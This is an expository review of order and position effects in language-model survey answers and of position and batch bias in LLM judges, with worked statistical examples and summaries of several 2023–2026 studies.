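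When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues averaged the answers of base models over different option orders, the answers to every census question were spread nearly evenly over the options, whatever the size of the model. Models trained to follow instructions varied more between questions, but their answers were still closer to an even spread than to the American population's answers. GPT-4 resembled the population most, but it was closer to the population than to an even spread on only 6 of the 25 questions.

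A model that spreads its answers evenly will seem to agree most with whichever group is most evenly divided, which affects claims about whose opinions a model represents. Santurkar and colleagues reported that base models were closest to people with lower incomes, political moderates, and Protestants and Catholics. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues point out that these groups' answers were also the closest to an even spread.

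### The QQ equality

Question order is harder to study than option order because the answer to one question can depend on the answer to another. Kang tested language models with the QQ equality, which Wang and Busemeyer derived from a model of judgment that uses mathematics from quantum theory. "QQ" stands for "quantum question", but stating or testing the equality requires no physics.

For two yes-or-no questions, A and B, the equality states that the probability of giving the same answer to both is equal in the two orders. This is equivalent to

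q = P(different answers when A comes first) − P(different answers when B comes first) = 0.

The share of people who say "yes" to each question can still change with the order. In this invented example, 100 people answer A first and another 100 answer B first. The last two columns show two possible results for the second group.

| | A first | B first, equality holds | B first, equality fails |
|---|---|---|---|
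| Yes to both | 40 | 50 | 55 |
| Yes to A only | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Yes to B only | 20 | 20 | 15 |
| No to both | 30 | 20 | 25 |
| Total yes to A | 50 | 60 | 60 |
| Total yes to B | 60 | 70 | 70 |
| Different answers | 30 | 30 | 20 |

Both results have the same order effect, with 10 more people saying "yes" to each question when B comes first. In the first, 30 people give different answers to the two questions in either order, so q = 0. In the second, q = 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10. A tester cannot distinguish the two cases from the totals for each question, and so needs to know how the answers are paired.

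Surveys of people nearly satisfy the equality. In the poll about Clinton and Gore, the two answers differed for 22.1% of respondents in one order and 22.5% in the other, even though the order changed both men's ratings. According to Kang, the equality also held closely across 72 datasets.

This doesn't mean that people reason in a quantum way, because a much simpler habit has the same result. Suppose people repeat their first answer with probability r and otherwise answer the second question as if nothing had come before it. If u and v are the chances of a "yes" to A and B when each comes first, the chance of different answers is

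(1 − r) × [u(1 − v) + v(1 − u)].

Swapping u and v doesn't change the probability that the two answers differ, so q = 0. With r = 0.2, u = 0.5 and v = 0.7, the answers differ 40% of the time in both orders. But when a question comes second instead of first, the chance of a "yes" rises from 50% to 54% for A and falls from 70% to 66% for B. If people were more likely to repeat a "yes" than a "no", the equality would fail for these questions.

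### Why the test said little about a model

Kang tested 18 pairs of questions on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small model. For each pair, Kang measured the probability of each answer to the first question, then wrote each answer into the conversation in turn and measured the probabilities of the answers to the second question. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probabilities of the four combinations in the table above. Most of the questions labelled their options A and B, and Kang ran these with the letters assigned both ways.

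The equality failed for 13 pairs and held for 5. But for 17 of the 18 pairs, the model gave one option a probability above 99% in more than half of the measurements, which Kang calls saturation. When the model was asked to answer as a survey respondent, 7 of the 8 pairs tested were still saturated.

In a survey, a 50% "yes" rate usually means that people disagree, but a saturated model acts more like one person with a firm answer to everything. If that answer is the same in both orders, q is zero, but this is not evidence of how earlier questions affect judgment. If changing the order flips one answer, q can jump to almost 1 or −1. For one pair, q went from −0.01 to −1.00 when Kang told the model to answer as a respondent.

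The letters also affected the results. For one pair, q was −0.56 with one assignment of letters and +0.92 with the other, for an average of +0.18. In 4 of the 13 pairs tested both ways, the equality held with one assignment and failed with the other.

Another pair of questions passed the equality test despite a large order effect, but only because the model never answered the two questions differently. When question A came first, the model said "yes" to both with probability 0.39 and "no" to both with probability 0.61. When B came first, it always said "no" to both. The 0.39 was the average of about 0.68 with one assignment of letters and 0.09 with the other, so it did not reflect a moderate opinion.

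Kang therefore recommends checking that a model's answers vary enough before treating its probabilities as a distribution of opinions. The results come from one model and one way of measuring answers, so they do not show that other models are equally certain. The same check is useful when testing for fatigue, because a weak position effect may never change an answer to which the model gives a probability of 99.9%, even if the effect is strong enough to change less certain answers.

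### One call or twelve

Results can also depend on how a tester divides a questionnaire between calls. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) had 37 models fill in a Lithuanian questionnaire about work, each time as a particular employee from a real survey. The questionnaire had 68 items in 12 short scales. For 30 of the employees and five of the models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, the researchers compared putting all the items in one call, splitting them across three calls, and using a separate call for each scale.

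Splitting the questionnaire into three calls shifted the answers by an average of 0.24 to 0.35 standard deviations, depending on the model. Splitting it into twelve calls produced larger shifts, up to 1.26 for Llama 4 Maverick. Repeating the same test on 100 employees without any change produced an average shift of about 0.09 by chance, which corresponds to roughly 0.16 for 30 employees. The shifts with three calls are therefore real on the whole, but chance could account for part of their size.

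Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė conclude that splitting the questionnaire makes the model play its role less consistently. But their comparison does not show which version is better, because they measured the shifts against the single-call answers, not the real employees' answers. Splitting also removes the influence of earlier scales and repeats the employee's description before each part.

The experiment cannot separate these causes from fatigue, since the items stayed in the same order. A tester could look for fatigue by checking which answers changed. Fatigue should affect the last scales much more than the first, because the last item comes after 67 others in one call but after only a few when the items are split across twelve calls.

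One result from the single-call answers does look like satisficing. The ratings models gave for one employee varied less than a real employee's (standard deviation 0.79 versus 1.19). Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė suggest that a model may choose a rating early and reuse it for similar items. They did not test this, and a model that represents each employee as a simple type would also give ratings that are too similar.

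### Whether option-order bias is satisficing

People who satisfice when reading a list, stopping at the first acceptable option, tend to choose early options, and harder questions can strengthen this tendency. Models don't consistently favour either early or late options. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, they generally did best when the correct answer came first. But Kang cites a study by Rupprecht and colleagues in which almost all of 18 models favoured the last options in questions from the World Values Survey. The uncompressed Qwen3.5-0.8B favoured "D", and many older models favoured "A" even when it was not first. Satisficing of this kind cannot explain a preference for a letter wherever it appears.

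The link with difficulty fits satisficing better, since the gaps were largest in the smallest model and often larger in languages other than English. But any fixed guessing habit would produce the same pattern, because a model that can answer fewer questions guesses more often. When a model can't work out the answer, picking "A" doesn't reduce its work, so it isn't satisficing.

Step-by-step reasoning reduced DeepSeek-V4's gap from 8.1 to 1.5 points, so the model probably could have worked out the answer to many of the affected questions. "Shortcut" is a fair description of those cases. It fits GPT-5.2 less well, since reasoning did not reduce its gap. Tjuatja and colleagues also found that reasoning made little difference, but they used opinion questions, which have no correct answer to work out.

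People with firm opinions are less affected by changes to a question, so Tjuatja and colleagues tested more directly whether uncertainty is linked to order effects in models. They compared how much a model's 50 answers to the original question varied with how much its answers changed when the options were reversed. In five of the six models trained to follow instructions, more varied answers were associated with somewhat larger changes (correlations from 0.13 to 0.37), which weakly resembles the human pattern.

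In the three base models, the correlation was negative and reached −0.85. This may be a result of the measure. A model that always picks "A" gives the same answer 50 times and so appears completely certain, yet reversing the options changes every answer. A model that spreads its answers evenly appears uncertain, but reversing the options hardly changes the spread. Repeating a question with the options in the same order therefore cannot show whether a model has a firm opinion or just tends to pick a particular letter.

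Even if the bias is a shortcut, these studies do not show whether models use it more as a batch goes on. A tester could find out by putting the same multiple-choice questions in slots 1 and 80 and moving the correct answer through all four places in each slot. Lower accuracy in late slots would by itself widen the accuracy gap between answer places, so the tester needs to correct the gap for how often the model guesses. In the simple model above, the average score over the four places is k + (1 − k)/4, so the tester can calculate k from that average.

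Suppose the average score is 92.5% in slot 1 and 85% in slot 80, so k is 90% and 80%. If the gap grows from 4 points to 8, the gap divided by (1 − k) is 0.4 in both slots. The model guesses twice as often in slot 80, but its preference when guessing is no stronger. If the gap instead grows to 14 points, the ratio rises to 0.7, which means the preference has become stronger, as satisficing theory predicts.

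## Position bias when a judge compares answers

The swap test checks for position bias by showing the judge answer A followed by answer B, then making a separate call with B first. Testers use it because a comparison of two essays or chatbot replies, unlike a multiple-choice question, often has no correct answer to move between positions.

If the judge picks the same answer both times, the order made no difference. Picking whichever answer came first shows a primacy preference, and picking whichever came second shows a recency preference. When the prompt allows ties, declaring a tie in one order and picking the answer shown first in the other also counts towards primacy.

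### Three measures of a judge's stability

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Judging the Judges*, describe judges with three measures.

Repetition stability measures how consistently a judge gives the same verdict when the prompt is unchanged. The tester repeats each prompt several times, finds the share of the most common verdict, and averages this share over all prompts. The maximum score is 1, but chance alone produces a score well above 0. With two options and three repeats, as in some of Shi and colleagues' tests, a judge that tossed a coin would average 0.75.

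Position consistency is the share of pairs for which the judge picks the same winner in both orders.

Preference fairness shows which place benefits when the verdict changes. It runs from −1, for a judge that always picks the first answer, to +1, for one that always picks the second. If p pairs go to whichever answer came first and r pairs to whichever came second, the raw score is

r × r/(r + p) − p × p/(r + p),

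which Shi and colleagues then rescale to the range from −1 to +1.

Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs in both orders. It picks the same answer both times in 70 pairs, whichever answer came first in 24, and whichever came second in 6. Position consistency is 0.70. The raw score is 6 × 0.2 − 24 × 0.8 = −18 on a scale from −100 to 100, so preference fairness is −0.18. The formula simplifies to (r − p) divided by the number of pairs, here (6 − 24)/100.

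A judge with no preference for either place could also have a position consistency of 0.70 if it were unsure about 30 of the pairs. Its changed verdicts would then split roughly 15 to 15, and its preference fairness would be about 0. By chance, 30 changed verdicts would split as unevenly as 24 to 6 only about once in 700 times.

### How much the bias varies

Two 2023 studies, one by Lianmin Zheng and colleagues and the other by Peiyi Wang and colleagues, found that swapping the order of two answers could reverse a model judge's verdict. Wang's group also found fewer reversals when the two answers had very different scores. *LLM Comparative Assessment* (2023) reports that Llama 2 Chat 7B picked the first text in 18% of comparisons of summary relevance but in 98% of comparisons on another task, so the same judge could strongly favour either position.

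Shi and colleagues tested this on a larger scale, with 15 judges, 22 tasks and over 150,000 judgments. The tasks came from DevBench, which covers software development, and MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions on subjects such as writing, maths and coding. About 40 models wrote the answers. The table shows six of the judges, all now old. A plus sign means the judge favoured the second answer.

| Judge | Position consistency, MT-Bench | Preference fairness, MT-Bench | Position consistency, DevBench | Preference fairness, DevBench |
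|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.82 | +0.01 | 0.76 | +0.22 |
| GPT-4 | 0.82 | +0.02 | 0.83 | −0.13 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 0.89 | −0.03 |
| GPT-4o | 0.76 | −0.12 | 0.80 | −0.12 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.70 | +0.06 | 0.76 | −0.02 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.57 | +0.18 | 0.23 | +0.75 |

Claude 3 Haiku changed its verdict on 77% of the DevBench pairs, almost always in favour of the second answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured neither position on MT-Bench but clearly favoured the second on DevBench. A tester therefore can't measure a judge's bias on one task and use the result to correct its verdicts on another. Prompt length had very little to do with the bias.

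Models that judge speech recordings also differ in which position they favour. According to *ParaPairAudioBench* (2026), Qwen2.5-Omni consistently favoured the first recording, while SpeechJudge consistently favoured the second. SpeechJudge's accuracy was 29.4 percentage points higher when the correct recording came second.

The bias can still be large in recent tests. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), eight judges compared chatbot replies that contained advertising, and swapping the order of the replies produced inconsistent verdicts 31.4% of the time on average. Even the most stable judge had an error rate of 24.4%.

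Piaget, Rosselet and Gaspoz (2026), in *Structural Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had four models judge 8,000 blind pairs of dictionary definitions, drawn from five established English dictionaries and from the models themselves. The judges preferred the first definition 65.7% of the time. If every pair had appeared in both orders, this would mean that at least 31% of the verdicts changed with the order. But the judges also favoured their own definitions, in one case by 73.3 percentage points, so the 65.7% reflects position bias alone only if each source came first about as often as second.

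### Why close pairs change most

Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, use a model that explains why some pairs are more vulnerable than others. In a simplified form, let q be how much better the judge finds answer A than answer B, and b the advantage of coming first. The log-odds that the judge picks A are then

q + b when A comes first, and q − b when A comes second.

If b is 0.5 and A is slightly better, with q = 0.3, the judge picks A 69% of the time when it comes first and 45% when it comes second. If A is much better, with q = 3, the figures are 97% and 92%. The advantage of coming first, b, is the same in both cases, but it changes the likely winner only when the answers are close in quality.

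If a judge sees two answers in only one order, a tester cannot separate q, the effect of answer quality, from b, the effect of position. A log-odds of 0.8 could come from a better answer, a better position or both. When the judge also sees the answers in reverse order, the average of the two log-odds for the same answer is q, and half their difference is b. Most judges return only a letter, not a probability, so a tester needs many swapped pairs to estimate b.

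Shi and colleagues found that judges were more consistent when the quality gap between the answers was larger. But their measure of the gap partly guarantees this result, because they calculated it from each model's win rate and counted every inconsistent pair as half a win. If a judge is inconsistent on every pair, all win rates are 50% and the measured gap is zero, no matter how much the answers differ in quality.

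Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, avoid this problem by using human ratings to measure the gap. Six small judges compared 200 school texts by how easy they were to understand, and also compared 200 student essays. Teachers had already compared the school texts in the same way, and human graders had scored the essays. The table shows results for five of the judges on the school texts. Its last column gives the correlation between each judge's ranking and the teachers'.

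| Judge | Consistent, all pairs | Consistent, closest quarter | Consistent, farthest quarter | Correlation with teachers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 57% | 96% | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 80% | 66% | 96% | 0.83 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 84% | 73% | 97% | 0.79 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 78% | 72% | 90% | 0.69 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 22% | 9% | 46% | 0.68 |

Every judge was much more consistent on pairs that the teachers had ranked far apart. The direction of the bias again depended on the task. When GPT-5.4 mini changed its verdict, it favoured the first text 97% of the time for the school texts, but only 3% of the time for the essays.

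Gemma 3 4B changed its verdict on 78% of the pairs, yet it ranked the texts about as well as GPT-5.4 nano, which changed only 22%. Brocai and Becker explain this with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn comparisons into a ranking. The model assigns each text a strength, and the difference between two texts' strengths is the log-odds that one beats the other. Reversing a verdict hardly changes how well the ranking fits the data when the two texts are equally strong, but changes it a lot when one is much stronger. Across the 12 combinations of judge and task, ranking accuracy had a correlation of 0.90 with consistency on the pairs that were farthest apart and 0.25 with consistency on the closest pairs.

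This is reassuring for someone ranking 200 essays of very different quality, but much less so for a developer comparing two similar models, since most of those pairs will be close. Brocai and Becker expect close pairs to matter more as judges improve.

### How a judge can be consistent and biased at once

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) report the largest evaluation so far. They tested 21 judges from nine providers in March and April 2026 and collected about 541,000 judgments. They used MT-Bench, JudgeBench and a third benchmark that they left out of the consistency tests. JudgeBench pairs contain one objectively correct answer and are harder to judge than those in MT-Bench.

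For 17 of the judges, the study measured agreement between repeated runs on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. It also measured the flip rate, the share of pairs for which swapping the order of the answers changed the verdict.

| Judge | Agreement between repeats, MT-Bench | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 18.9% | 36.7% |
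| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.959 | 12.7% | 38.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.932 | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| Average of all 17 | 0.944 | 9.9% | 17.3% |

Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both widely used, had the highest agreement between repeats and the strongest position bias of all 21 judges. The cause is the same as with repeated survey questions, though Norman and colleagues call the combination a paradox. A judge that always picks the first answer gives the same verdict every time the order stays fixed, so only swapping the answers can reveal the preference.

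Norman and colleagues made this more likely by running the judges at temperature 0, where the software always takes the most probable token. If a judge gives the first answer a 55% chance of being better, it will pick that answer every time, so a weak preference will look like a strong one.

They define position bias as the distance between 50% and the share of verdicts won by the first answer. In the example of 100 pairs, the first answer wins 118 of 200 verdicts, or 59%, so the bias is 0.09. Without ties, the bias cannot exceed half the flip rate, but Qwen 3 8B has a reported bias of 0.192 and a flip rate of 0.189. Ties may explain this, because each tie lowers the first answer's share of wins whatever the order. The flip rates are therefore safer evidence, and they support the same conclusion about both judges.

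Norman and colleagues predicted that three models built for reasoning would have a bias below 0.05, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro did. This result is weak evidence about whether reasoning helps, because they switched reasoning off or limited it in most of the models that offer it. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed only 2–4% of their verdicts, so the strongest models of early 2026 had little position bias even without long reasoning. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) also reports that stronger judges had less position bias, though still some.

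Some verdicts change by chance, so a fair test of position bias compares what happens when the answers are swapped with what happens when the same prompt is repeated. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison with 439 pairs. ChatGPT gave the same verdict 90.6% of the time when the prompt was repeated and 56.6% when the answers were swapped, so order mattered far more than chance. For GPT-4 Turbo, the figures were 85.6% and 81.8%. Without the repeats, a tester might have attributed GPT-4 Turbo's changed verdicts to position, though most of the changes were random.

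*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) shows how easily the two can be confused. Two OpenAI judges compared 29 pairs of similarly good answers 50 times each, with the answers in random order. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the most common one for that pair. Yagubyan also reports that with GPT-4o mini as the judge, the first answer won most trials for 72% of the pairs. But if wins were counted by place, a judge that always chose the better answer would have split its 50 verdicts about evenly between first and second place, but the typical split was far more one-sided. If wins were counted by answer, the 72% reflects a preference for one model's writing, not for the first place.

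### Three or more answers

Judges can also pick the best of several answers in one prompt, which researchers call list-wise comparison. Shi and colleagues gave four judges lists of three answers and moved each answer through all three positions. A judge counted as consistent only if it picked the same winner in all three orders.

| Judge | Consistent on pairs | Consistent on lists of three |
|---|---|---|
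| GPT-4o | 76% | 68% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82% | 67% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 62% | 55% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 70% | 34% |

All four judges were less consistent with lists of three than with pairs, but part of the drop comes from the stricter test, since the judge has two chances to change its verdict on a list of three and only one on a pair. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept its winner 82% of the time at each change of order, independently, it would keep it both times in 67% of cases, which is the figure Shi and colleagues found. The same calculation gives 49% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, so its actual score of 34% suggests that the longer lists themselves made it less stable.

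The three stronger judges seemed to favour later answers in lists, with preference fairness between +0.17 and +0.33. This may also come from the measure, which counts the second and third places together as "later", so a judge that picked at random would choose a later answer twice as often as the first.

Ye and colleagues found that consistency fell further with three or four answers, to below 50% for most judges. Chance agreement also falls with more answers, so these figures do not show how much of the decline is due to stronger bias.

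Ranking a whole list can produce a different bias. *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both* (2026) asked judges to rank texts that were meant to show five levels of humour or persuasiveness, presented in random order. Qwen 72B put the text shown first in last place in 67% of the humour rankings and Llama 70B in 39%, compared with the 20% expected by chance. For persuasiveness the figures were 37% and 16%, so Llama 70B showed no such bias there.

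### What judging both orders corrects

The usual correction is to judge every pair in both orders. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends calling the result a tie if the two verdicts differ, as Zheng's group did in 2023.

Suppose the 100 pairs from the earlier example compare two models, X and Y. Of the 70 pairs with a stable winner, X wins 40 and Y wins 30. If X always comes first, it also wins the 24 pairs that go to the first answer, for a total of 64%. If X always comes second, it wins only the 6 unstable pairs that go to the second answer, for a total of 46%. A tester who uses a single fixed order could conclude that either model is better, depending on the order. If the tester runs both orders and counts each of the 30 unstable pairs as half a win, X wins 55%.

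The correction removes only position bias, so a judge that prefers long answers will still favor the longer one in both orders. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) proves that, in a Bradley–Terry model with added bias terms, comparisons can reveal the effect of position but cannot separate an answer's quality from the judge's preference for a feature such as length. More comparisons do not help, because the longer answer is always the same one. The definitions that judges preferred because they had written them would also keep that advantage after a swap.

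Counting disagreements as ties also loses information. A tie can mean that the answers are equally good, that the judge can't distinguish their quality, or that a strong position bias hid a real difference. This rule would give Gemma 3 4B ties on 78% of the school texts, although the teachers had ranked many of those texts far apart.

Averaging probabilities keeps more information than comparing the two letters the judge picks. In the case above with q = 0.3 and b = 0.5, a judge that always takes the more likely option picks A when A comes first and B when B comes first, so the result is a tie. The average of the two log-odds is 0.3, which correctly shows a slight preference for A. The position bias cancels exactly only if coming first adds the same amount to the log-odds in both orders.

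Judging a pair of answers in both orders doubles the number of calls. With three answers, it takes three calls to put each answer in each position once, and six to cover every order.

Randomizing the order of each pair requires no extra calls and removes the bias on average. With 200 calls, a tester could judge 100 pairs in both orders or 200 different pairs once each. In the example of X and Y, the standard error of the win rate is 4.2 percentage points with the first method and 3.5 with the second. Judging more pairs is therefore better if the tester only wants to know which model wins more often. Judging both orders is better when pairs are scarce or when the verdict on each pair matters, such as when a developer uses the winners to train a model.

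Another option is to include position in the statistical model that produces the ranking. Leaving it out can make a judge look less discerning than it is, because in some statistical models, verdicts that depend on order lower the judge's estimated sensitivity to quality. In *OSCAR* (2026), Mixtral 8x7B was the second least sensitive to quality of 20 judges before the adjustment for position and ranked 15th afterwards.

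### Why a comparison of two answers cannot show fatigue

When a judge compares two answers in a fresh prompt, its context contains no earlier judgments, so its choice cannot show fatigue, no matter how many comparisons the tester runs this way.

To look for fatigue, a tester would have to put many comparisons in one conversation and check whether the flip rate rises. No published study appears to have done this.

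The closest study is *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026), which used yes-or-no verdicts instead of pairwise comparisons. Twelve models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, judged code, forum comments and meals, either in a fresh conversation or after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier verdicts. The earlier verdicts were mostly "yes", mostly "no" or evenly split. In 15.3% of cases, the most common answer after earlier verdicts differed from the most common answer in a fresh conversation.

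The average shift was about the same after 5 verdicts as after 50, whereas a fatigue effect should have grown with more verdicts. But after evenly split verdicts, the shift did grow slightly as the number of verdicts increased, and in a separate test of Llama 3.2 3B, the probability of "yes" was higher after 50 verdicts than after 5. Temkit also measured how far answers moved towards "yes" or "no", not how often they were wrong, so extra mistakes in both directions could cancel out.

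The direction of the shift is unclear. Temkit describes it as a move towards "no". But under the study's formula, the negative scores mean fewer "no" answers, and in two models the measured probabilities also moved towards "yes". This uncertainty does not affect the comparison between short and long conversations.

A tester could adapt this design to pairs by placing the same pair at comparison 1 and comparison 50 of a conversation, in both orders each time. The winners of earlier comparisons should be split evenly between first and second place, so that the judge does not just continue a pattern. Suppose that at comparison 1 the log-odds of choosing the better answer are 2.5 when it comes first and 1.5 when it comes second, which gives q = 2 and b = 0.5. If they fall to 1.5 and 0.5 at comparison 50, q has dropped to 1 while b is unchanged, so the judge has become worse at telling the answers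 apart. If they change to 3 and 1, q is still 2 but b has doubled, so the judge relies more on position.

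## Judges that grade many items in one prompt

In April 2026, Pipal and colleagues concluded that researchers can safely label 25 to 100 texts per prompt with most current models. Four months later, Hida, Ribeiro and Hida reported in *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews* (2026) that batches of only 20 changed up to 26.7% of a judge's decisions. Both findings can be right because the first study measured average accuracy, while the second compared individual decisions.

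### Stable accuracy, changed decisions

Pipal and colleagues had eight models label 3,962 tweets about content moderation that trained assistants had already labelled, for example by topic or by whether the tweet was relevant. For six of the models, accuracy with 100 tweets per prompt was within 2 percentage points of accuracy with one. Claude Haiku 4.5 never lost more than 1.1 points, even with 1,000 tweets. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano lost 27 to 36 points in batches of 250 or more, and many of their replies were too malformed to score.

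Hida and colleagues had language models read titles and abstracts and decide which papers belonged in five systematic reviews. Depending on the review, putting 20 papers in a prompt instead of one changed 5.6% to 26.7% of the decisions made by Llama 3.3 70B, an old model, and 1.3% to 14.0% of those made by GPT-5-mini.

Accuracy can stay level while many decisions change, because new mistakes and new corrections cancel out. For yes-or-no decisions, Xie and Alanwar give the formula

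share of decisions changed = e₁ + e₂ − 2 × e₁₂,

where e₁ and e₂ are the error rates in the two arrangements and e₁₂ is the share of items that the judge gets wrong in both. Suppose a judge is wrong on 15% of items alone, on 16% in batches, and on 7% both times. Batching then changes 17% of its decisions, 9% from right to wrong and 8% from wrong to right, but accuracy falls by only one point.

Pipal and colleagues also argue that batching adds less error than disagreements among human coders, which affected 6% to 21% of the labels. But their figure for batching is a net change in accuracy, while their figure for the coders counts every disagreement. A fair comparison would use the share of labels that batching changed, which they do not report.

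Changes in individual grades that cancel out do little harm to an estimate of what share of tweets criticise a policy. They matter more to a student who wants the right mark, or to a researcher whose paper is left out of a review.

The changes do not always cancel out, either. In one review with 2,048 candidate papers, Llama included 101 papers in batches that it had excluded when it saw them alone, and only 29 of these belonged in the review. Other figures from Hida and colleagues imply that it also wrongly excluded 13 papers in batches that it had included when it saw them alone. In total, 29 decisions improved and 85 got worse. The summary score still rose from 0.37 to 0.46 because it penalises a missed paper more than an unnecessary one.

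In the only review where about half of the papers were relevant, Llama included fewer papers in batches. It dropped about 78 of the 300 papers that it had included when it saw them alone, and added about 2. Hida and colleagues suggest that a judge may move towards including a moderate share of each batch. This fits the other four reviews, where few papers were relevant and Llama included more papers in batches, but the evidence is weak because only one review was balanced.

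### The same items in different batches

Xie and Alanwar compared batches with each other and with single-item grading. Their judges rated social media comments for harm, graded short answers to science questions, and guessed the star ratings of Yelp reviews from the text. Each rating became a yes-or-no decision: whether the comment was at least insulting or harassing, whether the answer was fully correct, and whether the review gave four stars or more.

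The table shows the percentage of decisions that changed when the same 2,000 items went into new random batches of 25. The figure in brackets is the largest change from a harmless alteration, such as renaming the item labels or rewording the instruction.

| Judge | Harm | Short answers | Stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 13.3 (4.6) | 12.9 (4.7) | 3.9 (2.2) |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.5 (6.2) | 11.7 (4.6) | 3.6 (1.7) |
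| Gemma 4 E4B | 13.0 (4.4) | 10.7 (4.2) | 2.9 (1.4) |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 15.7 (5.9) | 21.7 (8.4) | 3.5 (2.1) |
| GLM-4 9B | 16.2 (6.5) | 15.6 (8.0) | 2.9 (1.3) |
| Qwen3-14B | 11.0 (3.8) | 9.1 (2.8) | not tested |
| Qwen3-32B | 14.6 (5.5) | 10.3 (4.7) | not tested |
| Gemma 4 31B | 8.4 (2.6) | 5.9 (1.8) | not tested |
| GLM-4 32B | 11.1 (3.2) | 10.6 (4.3) | not tested |

On the harm and short-answer tasks, putting items in new batches changed 11% to 22% of decisions for the five smaller judges and 6% to 15% for the four larger ones. Larger judges were not always more consistent: Qwen3-32B changed almost as many harm decisions as Qwen3-8B. All of these judges are much smaller than today's leading models and gave their verdicts without reasoning first, so stronger judges may be more consistent.

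The changes barely affected agreement with human labels. Xie and Alanwar measured agreement by AUROC, the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen harmful comment above a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. AUROC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect judge. For the smaller judges, batching changed AUROC by between −0.033 and +0.010. For the larger judges, AUROC on harm rose, partly because they gave many comments the same rating when grading them one at a time, and ties lower the score.

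AUROC also does not reflect a change in overall severity, because it depends only on how a judge ranks the items. Gemma 4 E4B flagged 49% of comments as harmful when it saw them alone and 31% in batches, yet its AUROC rose slightly. The shift varied between judges. In an earlier sample, Gemma flagged 58% of comments about a racial group alone and 35% in batches, while GLM-4 9B flagged 49% alone and 55% in batches.

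Most of the disagreement with single-item grading appears even in small batches. With five items per prompt, 9% to 16% of decisions on harm and short answers differed from the judge's decisions when it graded each item alone. With fifty, the range was 12% to 23%. If the number of items already graded were the main cause, a batch ten times as long should have increased the disagreement much more.

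### How a small influence changes many decisions

Xie and Alanwar explain the contrast between AUROC and changed decisions with a threshold model. Suppose a judge gives each item a hidden score and answers "yes" if the score is above a threshold. Part of the score depends on the item itself and part on its context, meaning its slot, its neighbours and their order. Let D be the share of the variance in scores that comes from the context. If both parts follow a normal distribution and the threshold is at the median, so that half of all decisions are "yes", two random contexts lead to different decisions with probability

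arccos(1 − D) / π, or about √(2D) / π when D is small.

If the context contributes 1% of the variance, an item's scores in two batches would have a correlation of 0.99, and arccos(0.99)/π, or 4.5%, of decisions would differ. If it contributes 10%, the correlation would be 0.9, and 14.4% of decisions would differ. Even a tiny context effect therefore changes quite a few decisions, though ten times the variance changes only about three times as many.

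The square root appears because a decision changes only when the context moves a score across the threshold, and the typical size of that move is the square root of the variance due to context. If context accounts for 1% of the variance, it typically moves a score by a tenth of the overall standard deviation. Any item within about that distance of the threshold can end up on either side.

The loss of AUROC is proportional to D itself, so it is much smaller. Under the same kind of model, if a judge's scores have an AUROC of 0.80 when averaged over many contexts, and the context contributes 10% of the variance among harmful comments and 10% among harmless ones, the AUROC in a single batch is about 0.79. A developer who validated the judge on labelled data would probably accept that loss without noticing that about one decision in seven depended on the batch.

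Batching did little harm in the star-rating task. Placing reviews in new batches changed 16% to 21% of the written ratings but only 2.9% to 3.9% of the decisions, because most changed ratings moved by one star without crossing the four-star line. The task was easy for the judges, with an AUROC of 0.96, and the estimated context share was below 1%, compared with 6% to 24% for the same judges on harm and short answers.

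On the harder tasks, high confidence only partly protected a judge's decisions from batch effects. Even when the judge gave one decision a probability of at least 90% after seeing an item alone, putting the item in new batches changed the decision 6% to 21% of the time.

### Neighbours' order, slot and membership

Xie and Alanwar use the four kinds of regrouping described earlier to divide the changed decisions by cause. For example, new random batches changed 14.9% of Qwen3-8B's harm decisions, averaged over three comparisons. When each comment kept its slot but got new neighbours, 13.0% changed, so the slot accounts for the difference of 1.9 percentage points. When the same comments stayed together in a new order, 12.8% changed, so which comments share the prompt accounts for 2.1 points. Most of the remaining 10.9 points come from the order of the neighbours.

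The other smaller judges gave similar results. On harm and short answers, the neighbours' order accounted for 62% to 80% of the changed decisions, the slot for 5% to 17%, and membership for 0% to 14%. A student's mark can therefore change when the other answers are reordered, even if the student's own slot and the set of answers stay the same.

When an item kept its slot and the other items were reordered, the judge changed 4.0% of its decisions in slot 1, compared with 9.9% to 11.8% in slots 7, 13, 19 and 25. The judge has not yet written any verdicts at slot 1, so earlier verdicts may explain much of the difference. The rates in the later slots are similar, which suggests that decisions do not become steadily less stable as verdicts accumulate. These rates measure only stability, and the judge could still be harsher or less accurate in some slots than in others.

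### Editing the texts and the earlier verdicts

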